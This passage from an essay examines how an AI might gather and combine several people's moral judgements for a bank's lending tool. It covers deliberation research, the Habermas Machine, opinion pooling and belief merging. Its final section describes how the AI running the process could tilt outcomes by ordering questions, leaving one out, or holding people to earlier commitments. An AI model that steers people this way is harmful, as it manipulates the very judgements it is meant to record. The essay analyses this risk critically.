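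List thinks the first four conditions are hard to give up. If people may end with incomplete views, they can change their minds, but only by dropping judgements. Each person then has a fixed group of peers and keeps whatever all of those peers accepted. If Ben were Ana's only peer, she would keep p and have no view on q or u. Without minimal relevance, people can copy an opinion leader, which makes sense only if the leader is an expert. And a discussion that works only when people's views are already fairly close doesn't help much with wider disagreements.

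That leaves the requirement to treat each proposition by itself. List argues that effective discussion must consider connected propositions together, much as scientists can't test a hypothesis without relying on other hypotheses. An AI that ran separate sessions on p, q and u would run into the problem the theorem identifies.

When teachers discuss everything together, they can gain by misreporting their views. Suppose they settle p first, then q, and then accept whatever follows for u. If they are honest, majorities accept p and q, so everyone ends up rejecting u. Ben believes in the principle p, but he cares most about getting u accepted. If he pretends to reject p, it loses its majority, q still passes, and the group is free to accept u. The AI's record then contains an objection to p that nobody holds for the reasons given. According to List, a discussion that changes minds generally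 gives someone a reason to misreport.

Like the simulations of separate reflection, his model has a fixed agenda, so nobody in it can think of a new option. It also represents a change of mind the same way whether someone was persuaded by a good argument or just wanted the discussion to end.

### Agreeing on what the dispute is about

Christian List doubts that discussion usually produces consensus. He thinks it may produce a less demanding kind of agreement, which he calls meta-agreement, in which people agree on what the dispute is about but not on the answer. For instance, people choosing between coal, gas and wind power might all come to see the question as a trade-off between cost and pollution. Some would still want coal and others wind, but hardly anyone would rank gas last.

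When people think about options in this way, their rankings are single-peaked, which means we can arrange the options along a line so that each person has a favourite and likes the others less the further they are from it in either direction. If everyone's rankings are single-peaked on the same line, majority votes can't form a cycle, and with an odd number of people, the favourite of the person in the middle beats every other option.

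Ana ranked the options no tool, p cut-offs, q cut-offs. Ben ranked them p, q, no tool, and Chloe ranked them q, no tool, p. Together, these rankings formed a cycle. When three options are arranged on a line, a ranking fits the line unless it puts the middle option last. Each option is last in one teacher's ranking, so any line fits two of the rankings but not the third.

List describes a process that could produce meta-agreement. The group first finds the line that fits the most people's rankings, and then everyone whose ranking doesn't fit changes it as little as possible so that it does. Suppose the teachers come to see the question as how far the bank should rely on the tool's predictions: not at all, within the limits set by equal error rates, or fully. The q cut-offs are then in the middle, and only Ana's ranking doesn't fit. She swaps her second and third choices, and the q cut-offs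 now beat both alternatives by two votes to one, although nobody has changed their first choice.

This gets the bank an answer, but the answer depends on which option the teachers put in the middle. If they had put the p cut-offs there, Chloe would have had to revise her ranking and the p cut-offs would have won. The option of using no tool would also have won if they had put it in the middle. An AI that proposes how to describe the dispute therefore has a great deal of influence in this example. Ana also has a good reason to resist the swap. She ranked p above q because she is surest that approval should mean the same for everyone, and a line about how much to rely on predictions doesn't reflect that reason.

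### Evidence from deliberative polls

In *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy* (2013), List, Luskin and colleagues looked for this effect in deliberative polls. In these polls, researchers interview a random sample of the public, send them balanced briefing materials and bring them together for a weekend. Participants alternate between small moderated groups and sessions in which they question experts, then answer the original questions again. The researchers had data from nine polls, each with 132 to 343 participants. Across the polls, participants ranked three to five options on each of 13 issues, including electricity supply in Texas and whether Australia should become a republic.

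For each issue, List and colleagues found the line that fitted the most participants' rankings and recorded the share of participants whose rankings it fitted. Ana, Ben and Chloe would score two-thirds, the lowest possible score for three options if nobody ranks any of them equally. In the polls, the share rose by 10 percentage points on average. It rose by 14 points on the seven issues that had received the least public attention and by 12 on three that had received somewhat more. On three very prominent issues, including the future of the British monarchy, it hardly changed. The largest increase, from 52% to 80%, came when people in and around New Haven discussed how towns should share property taxes.

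The chance that two randomly chosen participants had the same first choice fell on nine of the 13 issues, and by about 5 percentage points on average across all 13. This is good evidence that meta-agreement, or something like it, can develop without agreement on the answer. It is weaker evidence that discussion gets groups out of cycles, because every issue already had an option that beat each of the others by majority vote before the weekend. Every issue also had one afterwards, though on eight issues it was a different option.

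The rankings may have become more orderly because people copied politicians they liked, which wouldn't take much thought. To check, List and colleagues used factual questions from seven of the polls' issue areas. Average scores rose by 22 points out of 100. Across the ten rankings with usable data, the share of participants who fitted the best line rose by 15 percentage points among those who knew more at the end and by 5 among the rest. Learning seems to have played a part. But people who finish a weekend well informed may also differ in other ways, and someone can learn what wind power costs without getting better at weighing cost against pollution. The polls measured directly whether judgements changed, but they measured whether judgements became better supported only through knowledge of facts. Participants weren't asked to agree on a statement.

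### Small groups and moral questions

Discussion can also make views more extreme. Suppose Ana discussed scoring tools only with other debt advisers, most of whom were mildly opposed. After hearing mostly arguments against the tools, they might all leave strongly opposed. Psychologists call this group polarisation. *Reaching Consensus in Polarized Moral Debates* (Navajas, Álvarez Heduan and colleagues, 2019) cites earlier experiments that found it in attitudes to gender equality, race, punishment and religion.

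*The Dark Side of Morality* uses "polarisation" for the tendency of social groups to split into increasingly extreme factions that each think the others are wrong. It tentatively argues that people may polarise less if they treat moral disagreement as something to negotiate and not as an attempt to discover the truth. If so, an AI that tells Chloe to treat Ana's and Ben's views as evidence about p might make the disagreement worse. But people reacting this way wouldn't show that there is no moral truth to discover.

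Navajas and colleagues studied moral disagreement among audiences at two live events, with 3,288 people in Buenos Aires and 582 in Vancouver. People heard short stories, rated how acceptable someone's action was from 0 to 10, and reported their confidence in that rating. In one story, parents hiding from soldiers smother their crying baby to save the rest of the family. In another, researchers delete a computer program that seems self-aware and has asked them not to. People then formed groups of three and had up to two minutes per story to agree on a shared rating, with no reward or penalty for agreeing. In Buenos Aires, they then rated each story again in private.

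Discussion made the group's average private rating more extreme (polarisation) in 41.1% of the Buenos Aires debates and less extreme in 42.5%. The shifts that made it less extreme were larger, at 1.49 points on average compared with 1.11.

Groups reached agreement more often when the person with the middle rating was confident and, in most comparisons, when the people at the extremes were not. The middle person also had the most influence on the shared rating, which can still be fairly extreme. If a group's ratings are 0, 9 and 10, the average is 6.3, but a consensus that follows the middle person will be close to 9.

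Some of these people did change their private judgements. In predicting where a person at one extreme ended up after their group had agreed, the starting view of the person at the other extreme had about half as much weight as their own. When the group failed to agree, the other person's starting view had essentially no weight. To see how much people would change without discussion, Navajas and colleagues had 98 students rate the same stories twice. Only 12.8% of ratings at the extremes changed, compared with 45.5% after discussion.

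The confidence ratings are less reassuring. People became more confident after reaching agreement, by about half a point out of 10, but they also became slightly more confident after failing to agree. If disagreement with a peer is a reason to doubt yourself, those who failed to agree moved in the wrong direction. A two-minute talk about infanticide is also a poor model of what the AI would do with its teachers. The experiment measured agreement and changed judgements well, but it did not show whether anyone's new rating was better supported.

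A group's verdict can differ from what its members think once they are alone again. In a doctoral thesis on collective moral judgement, Keshmirian had groups of four or five people consider dilemmas in which someone breaks a moral rule to help as many people as possible. Participants judged each dilemma alone, then together, then alone again. The groups were more willing to approve of breaking the rule than their members were alone, before or after the discussion. One explanation is that sharing a decision temporarily makes it less upsetting to approve of breaking a rule. *Moral-dilemma judgments by individuals and groups* uses a computational model to investigate what drives this difference. Whatever the explanation, an AI that recorded only the joint verdict would learn a judgement that its teachers might reject once they were alone.

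### The Habermas Machine

The first large test of an AI as a mediator came from Google DeepMind. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, built a system called the Habermas Machine, after the philosopher, and tested it in experiments with 5,734 people in the UK. Its participants never talk to each other. The system works like a mediator who sees each side privately and then proposes a form of words:

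1. The members of a small group, usually five people, each spend five minutes writing their opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. A language model drafts many possible group statements from these opinions.
3. A second model predicts how each person would rank the drafts, based on what that person wrote.
4. A voting rule combines the predicted rankings. Tessler and colleagues chose a rule under which very similar drafts can't split the vote.
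5. Participants see the leading statements, rank them, and write criticisms of the winner. The system uses the criticisms to draft revised statements, and participants rank those too.
6. Finally, participants choose between the best original statement and the best revised one.

To compare the system with people, Tessler and colleagues formed 75 groups of six and randomly made one member of each group the mediator. The mediators were trained and stood to earn a generous bonus if the group preferred their statement, but they weren't professionals. Participants preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time. They also endorsed it more strongly, even after the researchers allowed for its greater length (an average of 126 words, compared with 105). Outside raters found the machine's statements clearer and more informative. Their ratings didn't differ significantly on whether the statements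 summarised the opinions fairly or included the minority's view.

This is a modest advantage over amateurs. The underlying model, Chinchilla, is old, so a current system could probably draft better statements. The criticism stage seems to have been more important. Participants preferred the revised statement to the original about two-thirds of the time. In a separate experiment, participants still ranked statements higher when the system had been given their criticisms than when it had ignored them without participants' knowledge.

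To see whether people's own views changed, the researchers asked them before and after discussion how far they agreed with a position on each question. They measured agreement within a group by subtracting the smaller side's share from the larger side's. A group of five split three to two scores 20 points, and one split four to one scores 60. Agreement rose by about 8 points on average. Moving one person from the minority to the majority adds 40 points, so the rise is roughly equal to one extra person joining the majority in every five discussions. In one set of groups, the share with everyone on the same side rose from 23% to 39%.

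When 372 participants read and rated each other's opinions but saw no group statements, agreement within their groups stayed the same. Something about being offered common ground seems to have moved people, but the effect may not depend on AI, because an exploratory analysis found similar convergence in rounds where the human mediator's statement won.

People's own reports show that they can agree with a group statement without changing their minds. In 60% of rounds, they said their view hadn't changed, but in two-thirds of rounds, they said the final group statement expressed their current view better than what they had originally written. Perhaps the statement put their old view more clearly, or included a qualification they hadn't thought of. Tessler and colleagues add that people may endorse a statement because it describes the disagreement fairly. For example, Chloe could sign a statement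 that "some of us think approval must mean the same in both groups" without accepting p.

When views did move, they moved towards the majority somewhat more often than towards the minority. The initial majority grew in 29 to 32% of the rounds that began with a disagreement, and the minority grew in 20 to 26%. By the researchers' measure, minorities influenced the statements at least in proportion to their size. They made up 29% of these groups on average and had 29% of the influence on the first statement and 36% on the revised one.

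Tessler and colleagues repeated the procedure with 200 people chosen to represent the UK population, who discussed nine questions over three weekly sessions. Agreement within groups rose again. The researchers also found some evidence that separate groups moved in the same direction on five of the nine questions. Support for reducing the number of people in prison rose from 60% to 75%, for example, while views on Brexit didn't move. Separate groups may reach similar conclusions because they respond to the same good reasons, but also because they share the same gaps in knowledge, since this assembly had no expert testimony and the system doesn't check facts. The researchers found no sign that bias in the AI's statements explained the shifts.

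For the lending case, a bigger worry is that this measure scores agreement on each position separately. If the teachers deferred to the majority on p, q and u in separate rounds, agreement would rise from 33 to 100 points each time, and the AI would report three successes.

### Critics and successors

Some critics object to making endorsement the goal. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports Volpe's argument that a system built to maximise consensus may conflict with the kind of communication Habermas had in mind, since he didn't think people should organise deliberation around reaching consensus. It also cites Palomo Hernández, who argues that the choices of training data, target and voting rule each build in an idea of what deliberation is for. The paper concludes that participants need to be able to trace how the system used their contributions, and to contest and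 change the result. On this view, Ana should be able to see that her point about hearings became a phrase about "appropriate safeguards", and to insist on hearings.

Other objections concern what people lose when they never meet. *Computation and Deliberation*, an essay in Communications of the ACM, argues that AI should support the human relationships in democratic participation. Tessler and colleagues accept that private mediation removes body language and the chance to get to know the other participants. It also removes some social pressure, which was one of the main reasons for keeping the teachers apart.

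People may not want to take part. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) describes a survey of 1,850 people in Germany, who were less willing to join a deliberation if AI facilitated it, especially if they were already sceptical of AI. But they didn't see any output from such a system, so we don't know whether trying one would have changed their minds.

*Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) considers how the Habermas Machine might work with far more people. It suggests that optimising for endorsement in large groups could produce short, bland statements. It proposes dividing 1,000 people into 100 tables of ten, finding common ground at each table, and then repeating the process with groups of tables. People could inspect the statements at every level. The proposal still needs testing, and the predictions of how each person would rank a statement may be less accurate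 for people who write in non-standard English.

*Habermolt* (2026) addresses a different bottleneck. An AI mediator can handle thousands of opinions, but participants still have to read, write and come back as the discussion continues. The paper proposes delegating deliberation to AI representatives, which would save Ana, Ben and Chloe a lot of time. But if the representatives reach an agreement while the teachers are at work, none of the three has heard an argument or changed a judgement. The agreement is then a prediction of what the teachers would accept, which the AI could test only by asking them.

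Revel and Pénigaud (2025), in *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*, think AI systems that summarize collective opinion should help a group see where it might go, but shouldn't produce binding decisions. They also point out that most existing methods ask people to reflect little or not at all on their own positions. For the bank, a statement from such a system could be a useful draft for the teachers to argue about, but a bad substitute for their final views.

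### Are the new judgements any better?

The main experiments measured different things:

| Study | Agreement on a joint answer | Changed judgements | Better-supported judgements |
|---|---|---|---|
| List and colleagues | No joint answer | Rankings before and after | Factual knowledge only |
| Navajas and colleagues | Shared rating | Private ratings before and after, in Buenos Aires | Not measured |
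| Keshmirian | Shared verdict | Private verdicts before and after | Not measured |
| Tessler and colleagues | Endorsement of a statement | Positions before and after, and people's own reports | Ratings of the argument in the statements, but not of people's reasons |

The last column has little in it partly because nobody has an agreed set of correct answers to moral questions. Discussion can help when correct answers are known. Stafford's *The wisdom of deliberative crowds* discusses a 2018 experiment that used questions with correct numerical answers, run by some of the researchers who later ran the moral debates. Averaging the answers that small groups agreed on was more accurate than averaging the individual answers people gave beforehand. A 2025 preprint says such groups do better because they break a problem into parts. The teachers could do this with the factual parts of the lending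 case, such as how often applicants' files contain mistakes. It is less clear that the result applies to whether p matters more than q.

Agreement by itself is a poor sign of accuracy. *Working in Groups Can Help Republicans and Democrats Agree on Controversial Content* (Reissman) reports on an experiment in which more than 600 people sorted controversial social media posts. Those who worked in groups reached nearly perfect agreement on what should stay online, despite their political differences. A platform might value that consistency for its own sake, but people who agree about every post could still be wrong about many.

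In *Ill-informed Consensus or Truthful Disagreement?*, Stein, Romeijn and Mäs (2025) simulated discussions among agents with conflicting interests and limited information, who sometimes agree on an option they would disagree about if they knew everything. Some agents, the advocates, always argue for what they think is best for themselves. Others, the diplomats, switch to their second choice when the listener seems to have the most to lose from their first. Diplomats were more likely to reach consensus when the agents started with an accurate idea of their own interests, but when they started with a mistaken idea, the advocates converged and the diplomats didn't. An AI therefore can't make agreement trustworthy just by keeping people polite or encouraging them to be blunt.

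The AI could instead ask each teacher in private what changed their mind, and then test the answer. Suppose Chloe accepts p after a meeting. The AI could show her two new applicants who would both default but have unequal chances of getting a loan. If she can explain why the inequality no longer troubles her, and the explanation also works for cases nobody discussed, her new judgement has some support. If she can only say that Ana and Ben both accept p, it may still be reasonable for her to defer to them. But the AI shouldn't treat the unanimous vote for p as three people's evidence, because Chloe's vote is based on the other two.

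## Does the order of reflecting and combining alter the result?

If Chloe accepts p because Ana and Ben do, she has started combining the teachers' views before she has finished reflecting. The per-person procedure finishes all the reflecting before combining anything, while the pooled form of the joint procedure combines everything first. If combining the teachers' equilibria always gives the same answer as finding one equilibrium for their pooled starting judgements, the AI can use whichever procedure is easier.

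### Same teachers, two answers

In general, the order doesn't alter the result, as a variant of the lending case shows. Each teacher again starts out finding p, q and u attractive, but now the AI asks them to rate each one's attractiveness from 0 to 10. Reflection here consists of dropping the proposition with the lowest rating once one sees that the three conflict.

| | p | q | u | Drops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
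| Ana | 5 | 6 | 4 | u |
| Ben | 6 | 5 | 4 | u |
| Chloe | 2 | 9 | 9 | p |
| Total | 13 | 20 | 17 | p |

(Ben cares less about u here than he did originally, so he ends up with Ana's view.)

If the teachers reflect separately and then vote, p passes by two to one, q passes unanimously and u fails. The majorities are consistent this time, and the bank may not use the tool. If the AI adds up the strengths first and then drops the claim with the weakest total, it drops p, and the bank may use the tool with equal error rates.

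The vote doesn't count strength of conviction. Ana and Ben each gave up u by a margin of one point, while Chloe gave up p by seven. But the AI couldn't fix this by recording only how strongly people hold the judgements they kept, because those strengths add up to 11 for p, 20 for q and 9 for u, so u would still lose. The pooled result depends on the 8 points that Ana and Ben gave u before they dropped it.

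Should those 8 points count? Ana has thought about u and rejected it, so counting her initial attraction to it seems to hold her to a view she no longer has. But she may never have found anything wrong with u itself. She rejected it because she had to give up something, and if the group gives up p, she can hold both q and u. The AI could ask her whether she would accept u in that case, but it would need a record of what she gave up, not just a list of her final judgements, to identify the question.

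Dropping the weakest judgement is a crude version of the conservative reading of reflective equilibrium, in which the initial strengths of people's judgements determine what they revise. If reflection can overturn even firm judgements, we can't predict where it leads by adding up those initial strengths. The example therefore shows that the order can matter, but not how often it does.

### Can we compare strengths?

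Anyone who lets strength of conviction settle conflicts among Chloe's own views needs a reason to ignore it in conflicts between teachers. One possible reason is that fairness may require giving each teacher an equal say, however strongly they feel. Another is that strong convictions may come from temperament, or from never having heard a good objection.

Another reason is that the numbers may mean different things for different people. Chloe hands out 20 points and the others 15 each. She may care more, or she may just use bigger numbers. If we scale her numbers down to add up to 15, the totals are 12.5 for p, 17.75 for q and 14.75 for u, and p still drops out. If we instead set each person's weakest pull to 0 and their strongest to 1, the totals are 1.5, 2.5 and 1, and u drops out. The first correction assumes that everyone cares equally overall. The second assumes that the gap between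 someone's strongest and weakest pull means the same for everyone, so it treats Ana's gap of two points like Chloe's gap of seven. I can't see a neutral way to choose between these assumptions.

That last judgement is about the teachers, so the AI might look for more information from them. It could ask each one to compare p with a judgement they all share, such as that a bank must not refuse people because of their religion. This helps if they all hold the shared judgement equally firmly, but the AI would have to know that they do. Alternatively, it could treat strength as a sign of reliability and check whether Chloe's nines turn out right more often than Ana's sixes. It could do this for predictions about defaults, but it has no answers to check p and q against.

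Counting strengths also gives teachers a reason to exaggerate. If Ana reports 10 for p instead of 5, p's total rises to 18, u becomes the weakest at 17, and she gets the result she wants.

Discarding priorities partway through merging also causes problems. *A Principled Analysis of Merging Operations in Possibilistic Logic* (2013) considers rules for merging lists whose items have different priorities. If the merged list records only which items were accepted, and not their priorities, the result can depend on how we group the sources. We can continue merging by giving every accepted item the top priority, but this treats items that were very uncertain as fully reliable.

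The lending variant has the same problem. Suppose the AI combines Ana and Ben first. It drops u, records p and q at the full strength of 10, and adds Chloe's numbers. The totals for p, q and u are 12, 19 and 9, so u stays out. If it combines Ben and Chloe first instead, it drops p, records q and u at 10, and adds Ana's numbers. The totals are then 5, 16 and 14, so p stays out. Anyone who combines a large public's views table by table should therefore pass along the strengths as well as the verdicts.

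### When both orders agree

The two orders can agree if the method of repairing views matches the method of combining them. Pettigrew (2017), in *Aggregating incoherent agents who disagree*, shows this for credences, which are degrees of belief between 0 and 1. He imagines two influenza experts who disagree. Amira has a credence of 0.5 that the next pandemic will come in 2019 and 0.1 that it won't. Benito has 0.2 and 0.6. Both experts are incoherent because each one's credences should add up to 1 but don't.

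One way to repair a pair is to add the same amount to both numbers. Amira's credence that the pandemic will come in 2019 rises to 0.7 and Benito's to 0.3, and the average is 0.5. If we average first, we get 0.35 for each possibility, and the repair again gives 0.5. Another way is to multiply both numbers by the same factor. Amira's credence then rises to 0.83 and Benito's to 0.25, and the average is 0.54, but averaging before the repair still gives 0.5.

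Repair by multiplying gives the same result in either order if we combine credences with a geometric mean, which for two numbers is the square root of their product. If we take the geometric mean of the experts' credences in each possibility and rescale the results to add up to 1, we get 0.56 either way. Pettigrew proves that, within a broad family of ways to measure how far credences move, ordinary averaging fits only the first kind of repair and geometric averaging fits only repair by multiplying. More generally, the orders agree if both steps minimise the same measure from this family, taken from the new credences to the old ones. If the measure is taken from the old credences to the new ones, the orders can disagree, because one such measure pairs ordinary averaging with repair by multiplying. In the lending variant the two steps don't match, because reflection depends on strengths and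 the vote depends only on how many teachers are on each side.

Pettigrew gives an argument for requiring both orders to produce the same result. If the results differ and we have no principled reason to prefer one order, we can't justify acting on either result. He considers the reply that we should repair incoherent views before combining them, because combining them unrepaired can't produce anything of value. He answers that we can still repair the combination afterwards, and we have no reason to expect a worse result.

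That answer is convincing when repair is a calculation, but less so for Ana, who chooses which judgement to give up when she does the reflecting herself. An AI that repairs a pooled total makes that choice for her. Pettigrew allows that the source of people's incoherence might give a reason to prefer one order. The teachers accepted p, q and u together because they hadn't seen the formula, so showing it to them seems a better remedy than correcting their numbers.

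### New evidence

When reflection consists of learning a fact, the conditions for agreement can be stated exactly. Suppose Ana has credence 0.8 that more than 5% of the bank's files contain a serious mistake, and Ben has credence 0.2. An audit then produces a result four times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false.

By Bayes's rule, each person multiplies their odds (the credence that a claim is true divided by the credence that it is false) by 4. Ana's odds rise from 4 to 16 and Ben's from 1/4 to 1, so their new credences are 0.94 and 0.5, which average 0.72. If the AI averages their original credences first, it starts from 0.5, or odds of 1. The audit then raises the odds to 4 and the credence to 0.80.

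Now suppose the AI takes the geometric mean of the odds. Before the audit, this is the square root of 4 × 1/4, which is 1, and the audit raises it to 4. After the audit, it is the square root of 16 × 1, which is also 4. The credence is 0.80 in both cases. For any starting odds a and b,

√(4a × 4b) = 4 × √(ab)

The evidence multiplies everyone's odds by the same factor, so it multiplies the geometric mean of those odds by that factor too. This also holds when some people have more weight than others, as long as the weights add up to 1.

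Statisticians call a combining rule externally Bayesian if it always gives the same result whether people update their opinions before or after combining them. The term comes from Albert Madansky, who proposed the condition in 1964. In *Characterization of Externally Bayesian Pooling Operators* (1986), Genest, McConway and Schervish identified every rule that satisfies the condition and showed when the group's opinion must be a geometric average of the individual opinions.

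In *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling*, Dietrich and List (2014) defend the condition partly because it prevents manipulation. Suppose the bank will pay for a review of its files only if the combined credence exceeds 0.75. With ordinary averaging, a manager could avoid the review by releasing the audit before the AI combines the teachers' views, or get the review by releasing the audit afterwards.

However, Yang (2024), in *(Non-)Commutative Aggregation*, argues that the order should sometimes matter. In one example, Alice thinks there is a 90% chance of no disease outbreak and a 10% chance of a mild one, while Bob is sure there will be a severe one. They then learn there is an outbreak, so Alice becomes sure it is mild. Averaging their new views gives a 1/2 chance of a mild outbreak, while averaging their old views and then updating gives 1/11. The second figure is lower because Alice had thought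 an outbreak unlikely, which is a reason to trust her less.

The same thing happens with the audit. Ana gave its result a higher probability than Ben did, so updating the average implicitly gives her 68% of the weight. Yang shows that with ordinary averaging, the order doesn't matter when everyone gave the evidence the same probability, because the evidence is then no guide to who is the better judge.

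Whether we want this adjustment depends on why the AI consults people. If it consults Alice as an expert, her poor forecast matters. Yang notes that if it is deciding on behalf of Alice and Bob, penalising her might be unfair. The bank consults Ana, Ben and Chloe for both reasons, since it wants their experience and rules that people like them can accept.

### What order-independence costs

Geometric averaging can give a group a different credence from the one all its members share. Suppose Ana and Ben each think there is a 50% chance that a batch of files is accurate. Ana assigns 49% to clerical errors and 1% to fraud, and Ben does the reverse. The geometric means are 50% for accuracy and 7% for each kind of problem. After rescaling these to sum to 100%, the group's credence that the files are accurate is 78%.

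Yang proves that this sort of drawback is hard to avoid. With at least four possibilities, if a rule always gives the same result in both orders and respects unanimous comparisons between options and unanimous changes in how good an option looks, it must always adopt one person's beliefs. Pettigrew has a related argument for ordinary averaging. If we combine coherent people's credences in any other way, each of them will expect some alternative to be more accurate. For example, Ana and Ben would both expect 50% to be more accurate than 78%.

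The case for geometric averaging also assumes that people have the same information. Dietrich and List point out that if several experts each go from a low starting probability to 90% using separate evidence, the group should be more than 90% sure, because its combined evidence is stronger than any one member's. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) explains this using log odds, which measure the strength of evidence. A geometric mean of the odds averages the strength of everyone's evidence, but when the evidence is separate, we have reason to add the strengths together instead.

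For example, if Ana and Ben both start at 0.5 and independent audits take each of them to 0.8, multiplying their odds gives 16 to 1, or a credence of 0.94. If they both read the same audit, the combined credence should stay at 0.8. The AI therefore needs to know whether two teachers agree because they saw the same evidence.

### Moral reflection isn't Bayesian updating

External Bayesianity can help with the factual parts of the lending case, but it does not solve the problem for p, q and u.

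Bayes's rule describes how someone with coherent credences should respond to learning something. The teachers started with an inconsistent set, and a piece of algebra led them to revise it. A coherent reasoner would already have been certain of the algebra, so it couldn't have changed anything. Reflection can also add principles nobody had considered, such as the appeals rule r, while Bayes's rule only redistributes credence among possibilities already under consideration.

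In reflective equilibrium, people can also revise their judgements to fit their principles, as well as the reverse, so Chloe might later give up her judgement about the two defaulters in favour of a better principle. Under the simplest form of Bayes's rule, by contrast, people keep any evidence they have learned.

The teachers also share no factor of 4. The coin example moved Ben a long way on q, but someone who thinks fairness concerns how we treat people may give it little weight. List adds that changes of opinion in discussion sometimes have nothing to do with new information. Teachers who reflect separately decide for themselves how much an argument should move them, but if the AI pools their views before presenting the argument, it has to decide how much the argument should move the pool.

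### Merging beliefs under a constraint

Computer scientists have studied the same question for claims that are simply accepted, without probabilities. In belief merging, a rule combines conflicting, equally reliable sources into a consistent result that satisfies a fixed constraint. In the lending case, the constraint is that p, q and u can't all be true. Konieczny and Pino Pérez (2011), in *Logic Based Merging*, explain that belief revision, in which new information takes priority over old beliefs, is the special case of merging with a single source. So the same rule can repair one person's beliefs and combine a group's.

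The order can still matter. In *Belief Base Rationalization for Propositional Merging*, Konieczny, Marquis and Schwind give the example of a light that is on only when two switches are in the same position. The light is on. One source says that the first switch is off, and another says that both are on. The distance-based rule merges these claims by minimising total disagreement. "Both on" has a total of one, because it disagrees with the first source about one switch. "Both off" has a total of two, because it disagrees with the second source about both switches. The merged result is therefore "both on".

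But if the first switch is off and the light is on, the second switch must be off too. If we add this conclusion to the first source before merging, that source supports "both off", which then ties with "both on" at two disagreements each. "Both on" won earlier only because it was close to a state with the first switch off and the second on, which is impossible when the light is on.

Konieczny and colleagues prove that only one rule meeting the standard conditions gives the same result whether or not the sources take account of the constraint first. This rule counts how many sources allow each complete possibility and picks the one that the most sources allow. A possibility gets no credit for being close to what a source allows, and a source that conflicts with the constraint has no influence.

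This is a serious drawback in the lending case. All three teachers began by accepting p, q and u. If the AI merged those starting views with this rule, it would ignore all three and leave all seven consistent positions open. The order makes no difference only if repairing an inconsistent view means replacing it with no view. Reflection is supposed to do more than that, by finding out which two propositions Ana would rather keep.

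Konieczny and Pino Pérez emphasise another drawback of pooling everything into one set. Rules based on the largest consistent parts of the pool discard information about who believed what, so they treat an item the same way whether one person or ninety supported it. If the AI does pool the teachers' judgements, it should record who held each one.

Even with names attached, it has to choose what kind of compromise to seek, and agreeing on whether to reflect or combine first wouldn't settle that choice. In Konieczny and Pino Pérez's example, four co-owners of a block of flats consider a swimming pool, a tennis court and a car park. Building any two will raise the rent. Two owners want all three and don't mind a rent rise, one wants nothing built and no rise, and one wants the court and the car park without a rise. Under a rule that minimises total disagreement, they build everything and the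 rent rises. Under a rule that first minimises the largest disagreement, they build only the court or only the car park.

### Going back and forth

Real groups often alternate between reflecting and combining. The statistician Morris DeGroot described a simple version in 1974, and the philosophers Keith Lehrer and Carl Wagner built a theory of rational consensus on the same idea in 1981. Each person gives everyone in the group, including themselves, a weight, and the weights add up to 1. Each person then replaces their credence with the weighted average of everyone's credences, and the group repeats this step.

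Suppose the teachers' credences in u are 0.2 for Ana, 0.8 for Ben and 0.6 for Chloe. Ana gives half her weight to her own credence and a quarter to each of the other two. Ben and Chloe each give half their weight to their own credence and half to Ana's.

| | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Ben | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.475 | 0.45 |
| Chloe | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.425 | 0.45 |

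The final 0.45 is a weighted average of the starting credences, with half the weight on Ana and a quarter on each of the others. The AI could have calculated it in one step from their separate views. In general, people reach a single weighted average if chains of positive weight connect everyone to everyone else and at least one person gives some weight to their own view. Two factions that give each other's views no weight may never agree.

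List calls Lehrer and Wagner's model a probabilistic analogue of his own model of discussion. Their model avoids his impossibility result because people can move their credences partway toward each other's, which they can't do with yes-or-no judgments. But Dietrich and List warn that averaging can produce incoherent credences if a person's weight varies between propositions. The teachers would probably want to defer to Ben about loan officers and to Ana about debt, and that could make their combined credences incoherent.

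The rounds also have the same order problem as ordinary averaging. When Ana and Ben give each other half their weight, they end up at 0.80 if they average before the audit of the files and at 0.72 if they average after it.

The people in the model also give no reasons, and refusing to listen increases a person's influence. If Chloe puts all her weight on her own view while Ana and Ben keep their weights unchanged, both gradually move to her 0.6. An AI that saw only the final numbers would record this as a consensus.

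## How the AI that runs the process can tilt the outcome

Chloe can pull the other teachers towards her view by refusing to listen, but the AI has easier ways to influence the result. It decides which questions to ask, in what order, and how to describe the answers. The bank writes the AI's instructions and would like to use the tool.

### The order of the questions

Suppose the AI settles p, q and u one at a time by majority and treats each decision as final. Each proposition has two supporters, so the first two put to a vote will pass, and together they rule out the third.

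| Decided first | Decided last | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| p and q | u fails | Ana's view |
| p and u | q fails | Ben's view |
| q and u | p fails | Chloe's view |

The teachers' opinions are the same in every row. To get its tool, the bank only has to make sure that u doesn't come last. It could also leave out q. Then p and u would both pass, and together they imply that q is false. The bank would get Ben's view without a vote on q, the requirement he rejects.

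*A Model of Path-Dependence in Decisions over Multiple Propositions* (List, 2002) studies processes like this one, in which earlier decisions bind later ones. List calls such a process path-dependent if a different order could lead to a different outcome. In one example, each of a government's three members wants to raise spending on a different two of education, health care and defence, so each increase has a majority. All three oppose a tax rise, but they agree that the government can't afford all three increases without one. If they vote on taxes first, they reject the tax rise and later have to drop one of the spending increases. If they vote on spending first, they commit themselves to a tax rise that none of them wants.

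List proves that the order in which propositions are considered can reverse the verdict on one of them exactly when the starting views contain grounds both for it and for its negation. Majority views can contain such conflicting grounds even when every individual is consistent. A single person's views can too, so the per-person procedure isn't safe either. List imagines someone who believes that young people should be free to plan their own lives, which would rule out compulsory national service, but also that national service reduces youth crime, which would justify it. Using only valid inferences, an interviewer can lead this person to reject national service by starting with freedom, or to support it by starting with crime.

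Ana, Ben and Chloe each began by accepting p, q and u. In separate sessions, an AI could have brought all three to Ana's view by getting each of them to commit to p and q and then holding them to it. The vote afterwards would have been unanimous, so nobody would have had a reason to investigate. If the AI did the same thing in a group vote, Ben and Chloe could at least object that they still supported u.

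Unlike List's rule, reflective equilibrium lets people reconsider earlier judgements. But Chloe may not think to do so if the AI keeps reminding her that she has already agreed to p. This is another reason to show her the nearest consistent sets before she gives anything up.

### Insincere answers

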